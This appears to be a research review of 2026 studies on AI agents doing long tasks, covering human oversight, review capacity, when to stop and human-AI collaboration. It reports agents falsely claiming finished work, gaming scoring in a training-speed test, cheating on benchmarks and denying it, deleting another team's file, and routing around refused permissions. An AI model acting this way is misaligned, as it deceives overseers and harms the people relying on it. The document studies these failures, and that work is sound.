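*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks, chosen from 958 university computer-science assignments and 50 workflows from real research and engineering. The researchers tried candidate tasks on OpenAI's Codex agent and dropped those that were too easy for it or too hard to grade. The average task takes an expert more than 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours), and the average project has 104 files. Because the selection favoured tasks that were hard for Codex, the results are a poor guide to how often agents fail in general.

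An agent has to pass two sets of tests, one for the new requirements and one to check that everything that worked before still works. The best agents working alone passed both on 16.7% of runs. One of them, Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged less than 18 minutes per run.

Feng and colleagues read 50 failed runs, mostly by Codex and Claude Code, and found that simple coding mistakes rarely caused the failures. In a common pattern, the agent hit an error, made a superficial fix, reran the command and got the same error, then repeated this until it ran out of steps, without checking whether its plan was wrong. In other runs, the agent treated a fault in the environment as a bug in its code. Rewriting a program won't help, for example, if it can't reach a database because the database isn't running.

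Agents that made good progress often broke existing functions. Opus 4.6 scored 99% on average on the tests of those functions, yet it broke at least one of them in 22% of its runs. A reviewer could easily miss one broken function among a hundred that work. OpenHands with DeepSeek-V3.1 broke existing functions least often but completed the least new work. Agents on long runs also sometimes forgot constraints from earlier in the task.

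Feng and colleagues don't say how many of the 50 runs failed in each way. In the older METR failures, repeated actions had almost disappeared between GPT-4 and o1, but they were common again on these longer tasks. How often agents repeat actions may depend on the kind of work, since the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested a few months later mostly got past their technical obstacles.

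Many runs also failed early. Opus 4.6 completed less than 30% of the new requirements in 38% of its runs. Later steps in these tasks usually depend on earlier ones, so one early mistake can block most of the work. A person who checked such a run after a few minutes would have had a good chance of noticing it was stuck.

### What human help and test results added

The collaboration experiment gave two agents four kinds of help. With self-correction, the agent saw the benchmark's test results after an attempt and tried again, for up to three rounds. With a human plan, it received the main steps in advance, but no code. With interventions, it could ask a person for help up to three times, and the person explained what to do next but refused requests for code. The last condition combined the plan with the interventions.

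| Condition | Claude Code with Opus 4.6: passed | Agent's time | Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex: passed | Agent's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, one run | 16.7% | 17.6 min | 15.0% | 8.8 min |
| Self-correction from test results | 55.0% | 43.8 min | 40.0% | 26.7 min |
| Human plan | 58.3% | 15.4 min | 41.7% | 10.7 min |
| Up to three interventions | 58.3% | 39.6 min | 45.0% | 25.9 min |
| Plan and interventions | 61.7% | 35.4 min | 50.0% | 22.4 min |

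Human help greatly improved results over a single unaided run. A plan more than tripled Claude Code's pass rate without lengthening its runs. On a 1,000-minute task, raising the chance of success by 42 percentage points saves the person about 416 minutes on average, so the plan is worth writing if it takes less than seven hours. The agents asked for help two or three times per task, and slightly less often when they also had a plan.

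However, test results alone produced most of the gain. Self-correction accounts for 38 of the 45 points between the lone run and the best condition for Claude Code, and 25 of 35 for Codex. Extra attempts don't explain this, because with three separate attempts and no feedback, Opus 4.6 solved only 25% of the tasks at least once and GPT-5.3-Codex 20%. These figures contradict the paper's abstract, which calls the gains from self-correction "marginal".

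A person has much less to add when good tests already exist. A plan with interventions beat self-correction by 6.7 points for Claude Code and 10 points for Codex, which justifies at most 67 and 100 minutes of a person's time on a 1,000-minute task. A plan alone beat self-correction by 3.3 and 1.7 points, which justifies at most 33 and 17 minutes.

Good tests also take human work. Feng and colleagues wrote the tests for most tasks themselves, and each task took about 40 hours to prepare, including its environment and a model solution. The agents got feedback from the same tests that decided whether they passed. Few users start a project with a complete test of success, so the 55% is probably higher than self-correction would achieve in ordinary work. Self-correction can also do damage. Opus 4.6 left the old functions intact in 95% of runs after the second round but only 90% after the third.

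Agents can write their own tests. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined a codebase written entirely by AI and found that 14.3% of the development events it checked introduced an error. A test suite built by the same AI process caught these errors before the code was committed. This works for errors the agent would recognise. In the trading example, an agent that assumes the trades are independent would probably write tests based on the same assumption, and its wrong balances would pass.

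The differences between the four kinds of help are too small to rank them. With 20 tasks, a pass rate of 55% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Using the same tasks in every condition reduces the noise in comparisons, but a gap of 3.3 points is still less than one task. The increase from 16.7% to 55–62% is much harder to attribute to chance.

Two omissions matter more for judging assisted value. Feng and colleagues didn't count the time people spent writing plans and answering questions, so the experiment can't show whether the help was worth the time. They also don't say whether the helpers had already solved the tasks while building the benchmark. If so, the results would be inflated.

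The interventions also tested only part of error recovery, because the agent decided when to ask for help, and an agent stuck in a loop may not detect that it needs help. No condition combined a human plan with test feedback, which would be closer to how many developers work.

Newer agents would probably pass more of these tasks alone. By mid-2026, the best agents were passing about 83% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of shorter programming tasks. The tasks in version 2 took experts about three and a half hours on average. As agents pass more tasks unaided, there are fewer failures for any kind of help to prevent.

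### Why people step in

People who can interrupt an agent at any time do so for several reasons besides errors. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called CowCorpus by recording 20 people who each completed 20 tasks with a web-browsing agent. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round-trip flight for under $2,000, and each participant chose the other ten. Participants could pause the agent, act in its place and hand control back.

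Participants often stepped in to correct errors, such as when the agent clicked the wrong thing, acted too early or kept repeating a useless action. They also stepped in when the agent's choices didn't match their preferences. Sometimes the agent had ignored a stated limit, such as a maximum price, but often the participant had never stated the preference. For example, people asked for toothpaste and thought of the brand they wanted only when they saw the agent choosing another one. Participants also took over parts of a task that the agent handled badly, such as drop-down menus and CAPTCHAs. Some stopped the agent before it could repeat a mistake they had seen.

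Guo and colleagues don't report how common each reason was. The mix matters because better self-correction should reduce the need for people to fix errors and take over, but it can't supply a preference the user hasn't yet expressed.

Guo and colleagues also sorted the 20 participants into four groups by how often and how late they intervened, how much they did, and whether they gave control back to the agent. One group rarely intervened. Another intervened late and usually finished the task themselves. A third intervened often and took turns with the agent, and the fourth made brief, early corrections and then let the agent continue. The researchers chose the number of groups, and the sample is too small to show how common each style is. Even so, the average number of interventions can hide large differences in how much work people do.

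The tasks took less than two minutes on average, and people were in control for 14 to 24 seconds of that. Longer tasks would give people more to correct but would also make it less likely that anyone was watching when an error occurred.

A correction also has to change what the agent does. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Users Change Their Mind*, using simulated users who sent a message partway through a web task. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, met the updated request in 55% of 165 tasks, compared with 13% when it never received the message. The other five succeeded in 22% to 44%. Most successes came within ten actions of the message, so if a correction hasn't worked by then, waiting longer is unlikely to help. The study compared these runs only with runs that lacked the new information, so the failures could reflect difficulty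 with the task itself as well as difficulty changing course.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real programming sessions for moments when a developer objected to something an agent had done, and found 16,118. In 1,504 of them, the record showed that someone fixed the problem. In 91.5% of these cases the agent fixed it after the developer objected, in 5.5% the developer took over, and in 3.0% the agent corrected itself.

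The study leaves out errors that an agent repaired before the developer complained and errors that nobody noticed, so 3% is not the share of all their errors that agents correct. Agents made a larger share of the visible fixes where feedback was immediate. For malformed commands and similar mistakes, which the computer usually reports at once, they made about 20% of the visible fixes without prompting.

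In 23% of the episodes, the agent misreported the state of its own work, for example by claiming that a test or an upload had succeeded when it hadn't. The overall rate of problems per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of those problems. Such reports make errors harder to notice for anyone who reads the agent's summary instead of checking the result.

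### How many errors people catch

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies that directly measured whether people notice an agent's wrong turns. In each study, 12 employees of a large technology company supervised or reviewed Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays a log of its actions alongside screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They and the agent got a pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, a list of tuna recipes wrong in five of ten, and the savings from an annual aquarium pass wrong in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and made one up. Three participants noticed this, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

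The other two studies asked participants to judge whether finished answers were right, using different displays of what the agent had done.

| Study and display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second study: flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Second study: summary linked to evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Second study: list of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |
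| Third study: original log and screenshots | 54% | 92% | 233 s |
| Third study: log plus requirements and assumptions | 54% | 100% | 221 s |

The third study's published accuracy figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display.

Participants in the second study often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. They caught wrong answers least often with the flowchart, which emphasised those steps most. A sensible plan is poor evidence that the agent carried it out correctly. Listing the requirements and assumptions worked better but took longer. The comparison between displays is rough because each came with different questions and participants talked through their reasoning as they worked.

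The third study was better controlled. Its new display combined the agent's log with a checklist of the task's requirements, the assumptions the agent had made, and links to the evidence. When participants caught an error, it took them 230 seconds on average instead of 271. They caught no more errors, but they rejected fewer correct answers, which raised overall accuracy from 73% to 77%.

The new display also made people more confident in their mistakes. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 using the original display. With the original display, confidence was higher for the right answers they accepted, at 5.1, so a cautious user could have taken low confidence as a reason to look again. The new display removed this signal because confidence was about the same for right and wrong answers. Participants missed only 11 wrong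 answers with each display, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

A catch rate of about half is low for long tasks. In the eight-stage example from earlier, the finished work would be correct only 22% of the time. The catch rate could be even lower in everyday use, because these participants knew they were looking for errors and several said they would check less carefully at home. But people checking their own projects know more about what the result should look like. All the answers in these studies came from web searches, so catch rates for code or research could be higher or lower.

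People who approve an agent's actions one at a time can miss a wrong turn because, as He and Lim (2026) point out in *From Control to Foresight*, a step can look fine until its consequences appear. In their example, a traveller approves a cheap flight with a one-hour connection without knowing of the 30% risk of a delay. They propose that agents show the likely outcomes of several options before the person decides. They haven't tested the idea, and they acknowledge that an agent's predictions might be wrong or too numerous to compare.

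### When there is more work than people can review

A company whose agents produce more work than its staff can read has to decide what to leave unread, whereas in a laboratory study somebody looks at every result. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the main code. By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled and AI had written about 90% of pull requests.

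The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

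Reviewers catch fewer errors when they review less, even if they are as careful as before. Suppose they catch half of the errors in changes they read closely and none in changes they approve without comment. They would then catch about 20% of all errors if they commented on 39% of changes, and about 10% if they commented on 21%. The real decline was probably smaller, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and find nothing to say.

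The company saw no obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. Automated review may have caught problems that people no longer looked for. However, a company can only reverse changes that somebody has found to be bad, and He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how easy the code would be to maintain. They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which leaves open a slower decline.

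After the company set its target, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author, after adjusting for size. They received slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision. The company adopted AI tools enthusiastically and did not limit spending on them, so other firms may see smaller gains in output and less pressure on reviewers.

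In a survey of developers reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code. About half said problems were hard to spot in code that looked plausible. Only 20% kept or examined records of what the agent had done, so most relied on the finished code to work out what had gone wrong.

One response is to have another agent do the checking. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 code changes from open-source projects, each with a bug that people had eventually found and fixed. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, taking about ten minutes and costing about $3 per change. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time.

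The 50% that Yang and colleagues give for human reviewers isn't comparable with this result, because they built the benchmark so that reviewers had caught half the bugs before the change was merged and missed the other half. A more useful result is that Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, so it can serve as a second check that is substantially independent of human review. The benchmark can't measure how the model would do on bugs that nobody has ever found.

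The AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that required looking beyond the changed lines. Their performance also dropped by up to 25.5% on private code from a large company, where recognising a bug more often required knowledge of the project. Someone who knows the project can therefore still contribute a good deal.

People and agents also tend to find different bugs. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs coding agents reported with those the software's maintainers had fixed. The agents reported more local faults, such as wrong arithmetic or a missed special case. The maintainers' fixes more often dealt with incomplete handling of inputs or errors in the parts of the software that other programs use. The agents' reports resembled one another much more than they resembled the maintainers' fixes, so a second AI reviewer would probably add less than a person would.

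A person may lose that advantage by reading the AI's review first. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 developers reviewed code with planted faults, in some cases starting from an automated review. Developers found more low-severity issues when they started from a ChatGPT review, but this had no significant effect on the number of serious issues they found. The models were much weaker then, but a reviewer who wants an independent check could still look at the riskiest parts of a change before reading the AI's comments.

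## Stopping judgment: deciding when work is finished or should be dropped

After checking an agent's work, a person must choose whether to accept the result, let the agent keep going, abandon the approach, or pause until someone with the authority to decide does. An agent working alone faces the same four choices and often makes them without anyone noticing.

### What a wrong decision costs

Suppose a working result is worth $1,000 and each further hour costs $100 in computing and attention. Another hour is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 10%, since 10% of $1,000 is $100. If the chance is 30% every hour, success takes 3.3 hours on average and costs $333, so stopping now gives up an expected gain of $667. If the chance is 2%, letting the agent run for up to eight more hours loses about $600 on average. Money already spent doesn't affect either calculation.

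Nobody knows the exact chance that the next hour will bring success, but each failed hour lowers the estimate. Suppose an approach is equally likely to be hopeless or to have a 30% chance of success each hour. The first hour then has a 15% chance of success. After two failed hours, the chance for the next is just under 10%, and it is time to abandon the approach. Long tasks complicate this rule because an hour that can't finish the job may still bring it closer. The person then has to weigh all the remaining hours of work against the chance that they end in success.

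Accepting a result too early can be expensive. If a finished result has a one-in-three chance of being wrong, and using a wrong one would do $3,000 of damage, a check that catches half the errors saves $500 on average. Pausing also makes sense before an action that could harm someone who hasn't agreed to it. If an agent is about to delete a shared file that would cost $500 to rebuild, asking a question that takes $3 of a person's time is worthwhile if there is more than a 0.6% chance that anyone needs the file.

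### Claims that the work is finished

Agents tend to overestimate their chances of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared agents' forecasts on coding tasks with their results. GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded on 35% of tasks, Opus 4.5 on 27% and Gemini 3 Pro on 22%, but all three predicted much higher rates. In one example, the agent's forecast was 72% before it had written any code and 78% partway through. Overconfidence may lead an agent to continue with a hopeless approach or to hand over unfinished work.

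Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents report unfinished work honestly. They gave 12 models five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. The files were short enough for each model to handle all at once, and a file counted as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

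Agents falsely claimed 409 times to have done a complete review. They opened every file in only 366 runs, so at most 366 such claims could have been true, and a user who believed one would have been right less than half the time. Agents that made false claims missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents made them open more files, but it didn't make them more honest about the remaining gaps. More capable models weren't more honest about gaps either. However, the researchers deliberately made the jobs hard to review thoroughly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so false claims are probably more common in these jobs than in easy work.

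Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, because a grader who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the agent did the work. Their experiment didn't test this explanation, but it did show that some false claims are easy to detect, since a program can compare the files in a project with those the agent opened. A person is more useful for judging whether the agent's work was what they needed.

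*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but had uploaded its code to the wrong place, so the change never reached the pull request the user wanted. Overstated success made up 69% of the false claims in that study. In one of the sessions Tang and colleagues analysed, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature worked from end to end. The agent replied that all ten of its tasks were complete, but the developer then got an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

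*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) offers a reason for such mistakes. The agent it tested on business software almost always reported success, whether or not it had achieved the business goal. The software returned an error if the agent's code was malformed, but not if the agent broke a company policy or made a poor choice. Code that ran without errors was therefore weak evidence that the job was finished.

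Agents also continue when they have reason to stop, as in the loops that Feng and colleagues found in LongCLI-Bench. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents searching for information often judged a source's results useless but kept querying it. Permission to stop made one small model, Qwen3-8B, stop earlier, but without regard to the evidence. Agents given a limit on the number of actions tended to stop near it, so such a limit controls the cost of a run without improving the decision about when to stop.

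*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether agents hold back when they should not act at all, by pairing tasks that an agent should carry out with similar ones that it should leave alone. The best of 17 models handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of 263 pairs. On average, models were 21 percentage points more accurate when they should act than when they should hold back. An agent's skill at finishing tasks is therefore a poor guide to whether it will pause at the right time.

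### Passing the test without doing the job

Specification gaming, which includes reward hacking, means meeting the stated measure of success without achieving its purpose. An automatic test may not catch it, so a person deciding whether to accept a result could mistake unfinished work for finished work.

In a 2026 test, Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 tried to speed up the training of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The classifier had to reach 94% accuracy using one graphics processor, and the record was 1.98 seconds. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the record program. Given an older program, they cut its measured time by about 23%, mainly by shortening a training schedule that the evaluators had padded. Fable had the better idea of training on shrunken pictures first and full-sized ones later.

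Fable's measured improvement over the record program was 22%, but part of that came from gaming the scoring. Fable moved some of the work outside the timed period, resubmitted the same code hoping to get a faster machine, and left the processor idle for a minute to cool it before timing began. After removing these tricks and running the best solution 200 times, the evaluators measured a time of 1.83 seconds, which was still a record but a 7.6% improvement.

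Some of the gaming followed a bad stopping rule. In its best run, Fable declared the work complete after using half its budget, because it expected little from further attempts. The test program automatically prompted it to continue until the budget ran out, and Fable then tried the cooling trick. Two other runs also turned to gaming right after such a prompt. A person could have accepted the work when Fable first stopped, but might have missed a further improvement, since Fable later attempted at least one more genuine speedup.

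Someone who knows why the test exists can reject these tricks even if the rules don't mention them. It was meant to find a more efficient way to train a model, and cooling the processor before starting the clock doesn't do that. The person has to know about the trick, though. In its notes, Fable distinguished its "genuine" speedups from its machine lottery, but it also credited one run with techniques that were already in the program that run started from. The evaluators had to audit the code and repeat the measurements to find out what had worked.

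Newer models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures cheating across 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Over 20 such tasks, the chance that a model cheats at least once would be about 15% at a rate of 0.8% and 81% at 8.0%. The scenarios may offer more opportunities to cheat than most work does, so these figures are not forecasts for an ordinary project.

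Gray Swan also counts behavior other than tampering with a score. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. The agent reached the stated goal, but it should have paused and asked the other team.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for checking. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it examined cheated in tests of hacking ability, with GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in 12.6% of its runs. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, most of the models did not admit cheating when asked.

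Promising to accept any work that passes the tests may also encourage agents to game them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with six leading models working in teams. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other submissions. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. A person who rejects a gamed result should therefore also prevent other agents on the project from seeing it.

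### How often people and agents stop

The largest body of evidence on stopping in everyday work comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 to early 2026. The study divides each session into turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

People with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also let Claude act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions by their 750th, compared with about 20% among people with fewer than 50. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and if their turns are longer, they have more time to interrupt each one.

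Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted Claude more often as tasks got harder, but interruptions rose more slowly than questions did. On complex tasks, Claude asked questions more often than people interrupted it.

The reasons for stopping show that the four decisions arise in ordinary use. When Claude stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time and to get approval before acting 11% of the time. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). They also interrupted because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much (17%), or because they had received enough help to continue on their own (7%). Another Claude model assigned these reasons, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions.

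Logs like these can't show whether a stop was right. If a user cancels a run, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded if left running. If Claude asks a question, the log doesn't show whether it could have found the answer itself. A run that should have stopped but didn't looks like any other long turn. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Researchers could test this by copying a random sample of interrupted runs, letting the copies continue in isolation, and comparing the results with what the users got by stepping in.

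When Anthropic's own staff used Claude, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures don't show which of the remaining interventions were necessary.

### How well people judge when to stop

People often struggle to abandon failing projects. In an experiment from the 1970s, the psychologist Barry Staw found that people put more money into a failing investment when they had chosen it themselves. Researchers have since described the same pattern, called escalation of commitment, in projects such as the Sydney Opera House and Denver's airport.

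Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini a version of Staw's task, in which it had to divide $20 million between two parts of a company, one of which it had funded earlier. Unlike Staw's participants, the model cut its losses, giving the division it had funded an average of $4.65 million if that choice had done badly and $14.41 million if it had done well. But when two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they escalated their commitment in 99.2% of trials. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no effect of past spending on the decisions of one open-weight model, whereas in people it raises the rate of continuing by about 35 percentage points.

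The closest direct comparison is *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), in which models played a fishing game that people had played in an earlier study. A player filled a net with one kind of animal, and switching to another kind meant losing the catch so far. Offers changed over time, so switching was sometimes better. The persistence score in the table, which would be zero for a perfect player, measures how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay.

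| Player | Persistence score | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |

People held on too long, GPT-5 held on even longer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was not significantly different from people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never gave up its first choice in 30 of its 40 games, and it switched too rarely overall to get a meaningful score. These models are now old, and players in the game could see every offer, whereas people and agents on a long task have to guess what continuing would bring. No published study appears to have compared people's and agents' decisions to stop on the same real long task. The claim that people are better at deciding when to stop therefore rests mostly on agents' mistakes, without a comparable count of people's mistakes.

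There is less evidence on how often people stop useful work too early. In the Magentic-UI studies, reviewers sometimes rejected right answers. Some runs that Claude Code users cancelled for being slow may also have been nearly finished.

Approval prompts are supposed to make an agent pause for someone with authority, but people often approve out of habit. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved actions one at a time allowed 40% of the requests that went beyond what the agent should have done. In the study's initial sample, rules that participants wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual approvals did.

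Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Tests with dangerous commands are a better measure. The website Hyrax reports that human testers blocked 13.6% of 1,053 such commands, while an automatic classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. Anthropic published the underlying results to support replacing manual approval with its classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome.

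Refusing a permission request may not stop an agent either. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent continued by another route. The developer couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit they had tried to set.

People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some of those plans may have been worse than the average command, but the difference suggests that it is better for people to focus on a few decisions with large consequences than to approve every step.

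## What people and agents achieve together compared with either alone

Researchers can measure how much people and agents accomplish together only by comparing finished work, not by counting the mistakes of agents or their supervisors. In a complete test, they would randomly assign the same tasks to people working alone, agents working alone, and people working with agents, and record how much time each person spent. Kulveit and colleagues proposed an experiment with all three conditions, but each of the main studies so far lacks at least one.

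### What a missing condition hides

Suppose a task takes a person ten hours. An agent alone gets it right 60% of the time, and a person needs an hour to check the result. Together, they get it right 85% of the time, and the person spends three hours. If either attempt fails, the person notices and does the task by hand.

Working together then takes 4.5 hours of human time on average (3 plus 15% of 10), 5.5 hours less than working without AI. Leaving the agent alone and checking its result takes 5 hours (1 plus 40% of 10). Without an agent-alone condition, researchers would attribute the full 5.5-hour saving to the collaboration, even though steering the agent saves only half an hour more than checking its work at the end.

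Researchers can usually add an agent-alone condition easily, since they can run an agent as often as they like. In one experiment, for instance, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 perform each task three times and found that the time it took for the steps it finished varied little.

Measuring how people perform alone is harder. Someone who has solved a problem once can't solve it afresh, so researchers have to compare different people or different tasks, and they need many of both to average out the differences. Skilled people are also expensive. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes estimating how long a task would take without AI and measuring only how long it takes with the latest AI. For example, it estimates that a basic JavaScript interpreter would take 80 hours to write without AI. Testing a new model on 50 tasks that take an hour each with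 AI would cost roughly $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in a valuable field. But the result would depend heavily on the estimates, and people's estimates of how much time AI saves them have been badly wrong.

### Freelance jobs with expert feedback

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 322 jobs from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, to compare agents working alone with agents that received human feedback. Experienced freelancers turned each job post into 5 to 20 criteria, and a result counted as complete only if it met every criterion they had labelled critical or important. When an agent failed, a freelancer marked each criterion as passed or failed and explained what was wrong, and the agent tried again.

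| Model | Jobs completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback | Gain in percentage points | Gain relative to working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 11.5 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 12.4 | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 14.0 | 71% |

The technology news site VentureBeat wrote that human help raised completion rates "by up to 70%" in an Upwork study of more than 300 jobs, which had the same three models and nearly identical results. That figure matches GPT-5's relative gain, from 63 completed jobs to 108, and is not the share of jobs that agents completed with human help. GPT-5 still failed two-thirds of the jobs after an expert had told it what was wrong.

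The relative gain was largest for GPT-5 partly because it completed the fewest jobs alone. In percentage points, the three models gained similar amounts. Results for single categories varied more. Claude's completion rate in data science rose from 64% to 93%, but this was a rise from nine to 13 of only 14 jobs. In the 91 engineering and architecture jobs, Claude's rate rose only from 56% to 60%, while Gemini's rose from 33% to 56%.

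Some of the gain may have come from the second try itself, not the feedback. UpBench did not test agents repeating failed jobs without feedback, and in LongCLI-Bench repeated attempts alone solved some additional tasks. The experts also based their feedback on the same criteria that decided the final grade. A client who discovers the requirements while looking at a draft could not give such complete feedback. However, the completion rates after feedback are slightly too low because some failed jobs never got a second attempt.

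The study also had no condition in which people worked alone. Every job came from a contract that a freelancer had completed and a client had paid for, but the graders did not see that work, so nobody knows how often it would have met the same criteria. Strict criteria could fail many results that clients accepted. VentureBeat reports that the criteria left out style and subjective quality, so a client could also reject an agent's work that met all of them.

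The study does allow a rough estimate of whether the feedback was worth its cost. Yi and colleagues compare a more expensive method H with a cheaper method L by calculating the task value at which they break even:

V* = (c_H − c_L) / (s_H − s_L)

where c is the cost of a method and s its chance of success. VentureBeat gives the average time for a round of review as 20 minutes, which would cost $20 at $60 an hour. Someone has to review the first attempt in any case to find out whether it failed. About 74% of GPT-5's jobs went on to a second attempt and a second review, which adds about $15 per job on average and raises the completion rate by 14 points. The second round therefore pays if a finished job is worth more than about $105. For Claude, which needed fewer second attempts but gained less from them, the figure is about $86. The jobs in Upwork's study were worth up to $500, so the feedback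 would have paid for many of them.

Upwork earns its money from human freelance work, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents need experts. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Rabinovich, co-wrote the paper. Upwork also chose simple, well-defined jobs so that agents would have a chance of completing them. Such jobs make up less than 6% of the value of work on its platform, and Rabinovich told VentureBeat that agents might not be able to do the more valuable ones at all. All three models are now well behind the leading ones, which probably complete more of these jobs alone and leave less to fix through feedback.

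### How professionals use what agents produce

Workers take what is useful from an agent's output and carry on, often in other software, usually without a list of criteria to mark it against. In *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded 115 hours of 50 professionals from 40 occupations working this way with Claude. Each brought problems from their own job that would take at least an hour and five connected steps, and worked on them in two sessions.

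Two annotators labelled what the participants did with 692 of the agents' contributions. Participants adopted 65.9% as they were, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. For example, one participant used an AI-generated music track unchanged in a video project. An architect kept the general layout of Claude's floor plan but rebuilt the walls to fix the lobby and storage areas. A video producer dropped a generated clip because its sound was unusable.

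People therefore changed or discarded about a third of the contributions they dealt with, a considerable amount of work even on tasks they had chosen to do with an agent. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found a similar proportion using a different measure. The 1,819 academic scientists they studied using ChatGPT asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests on average, and more often when a request called for greater scientific expertise.

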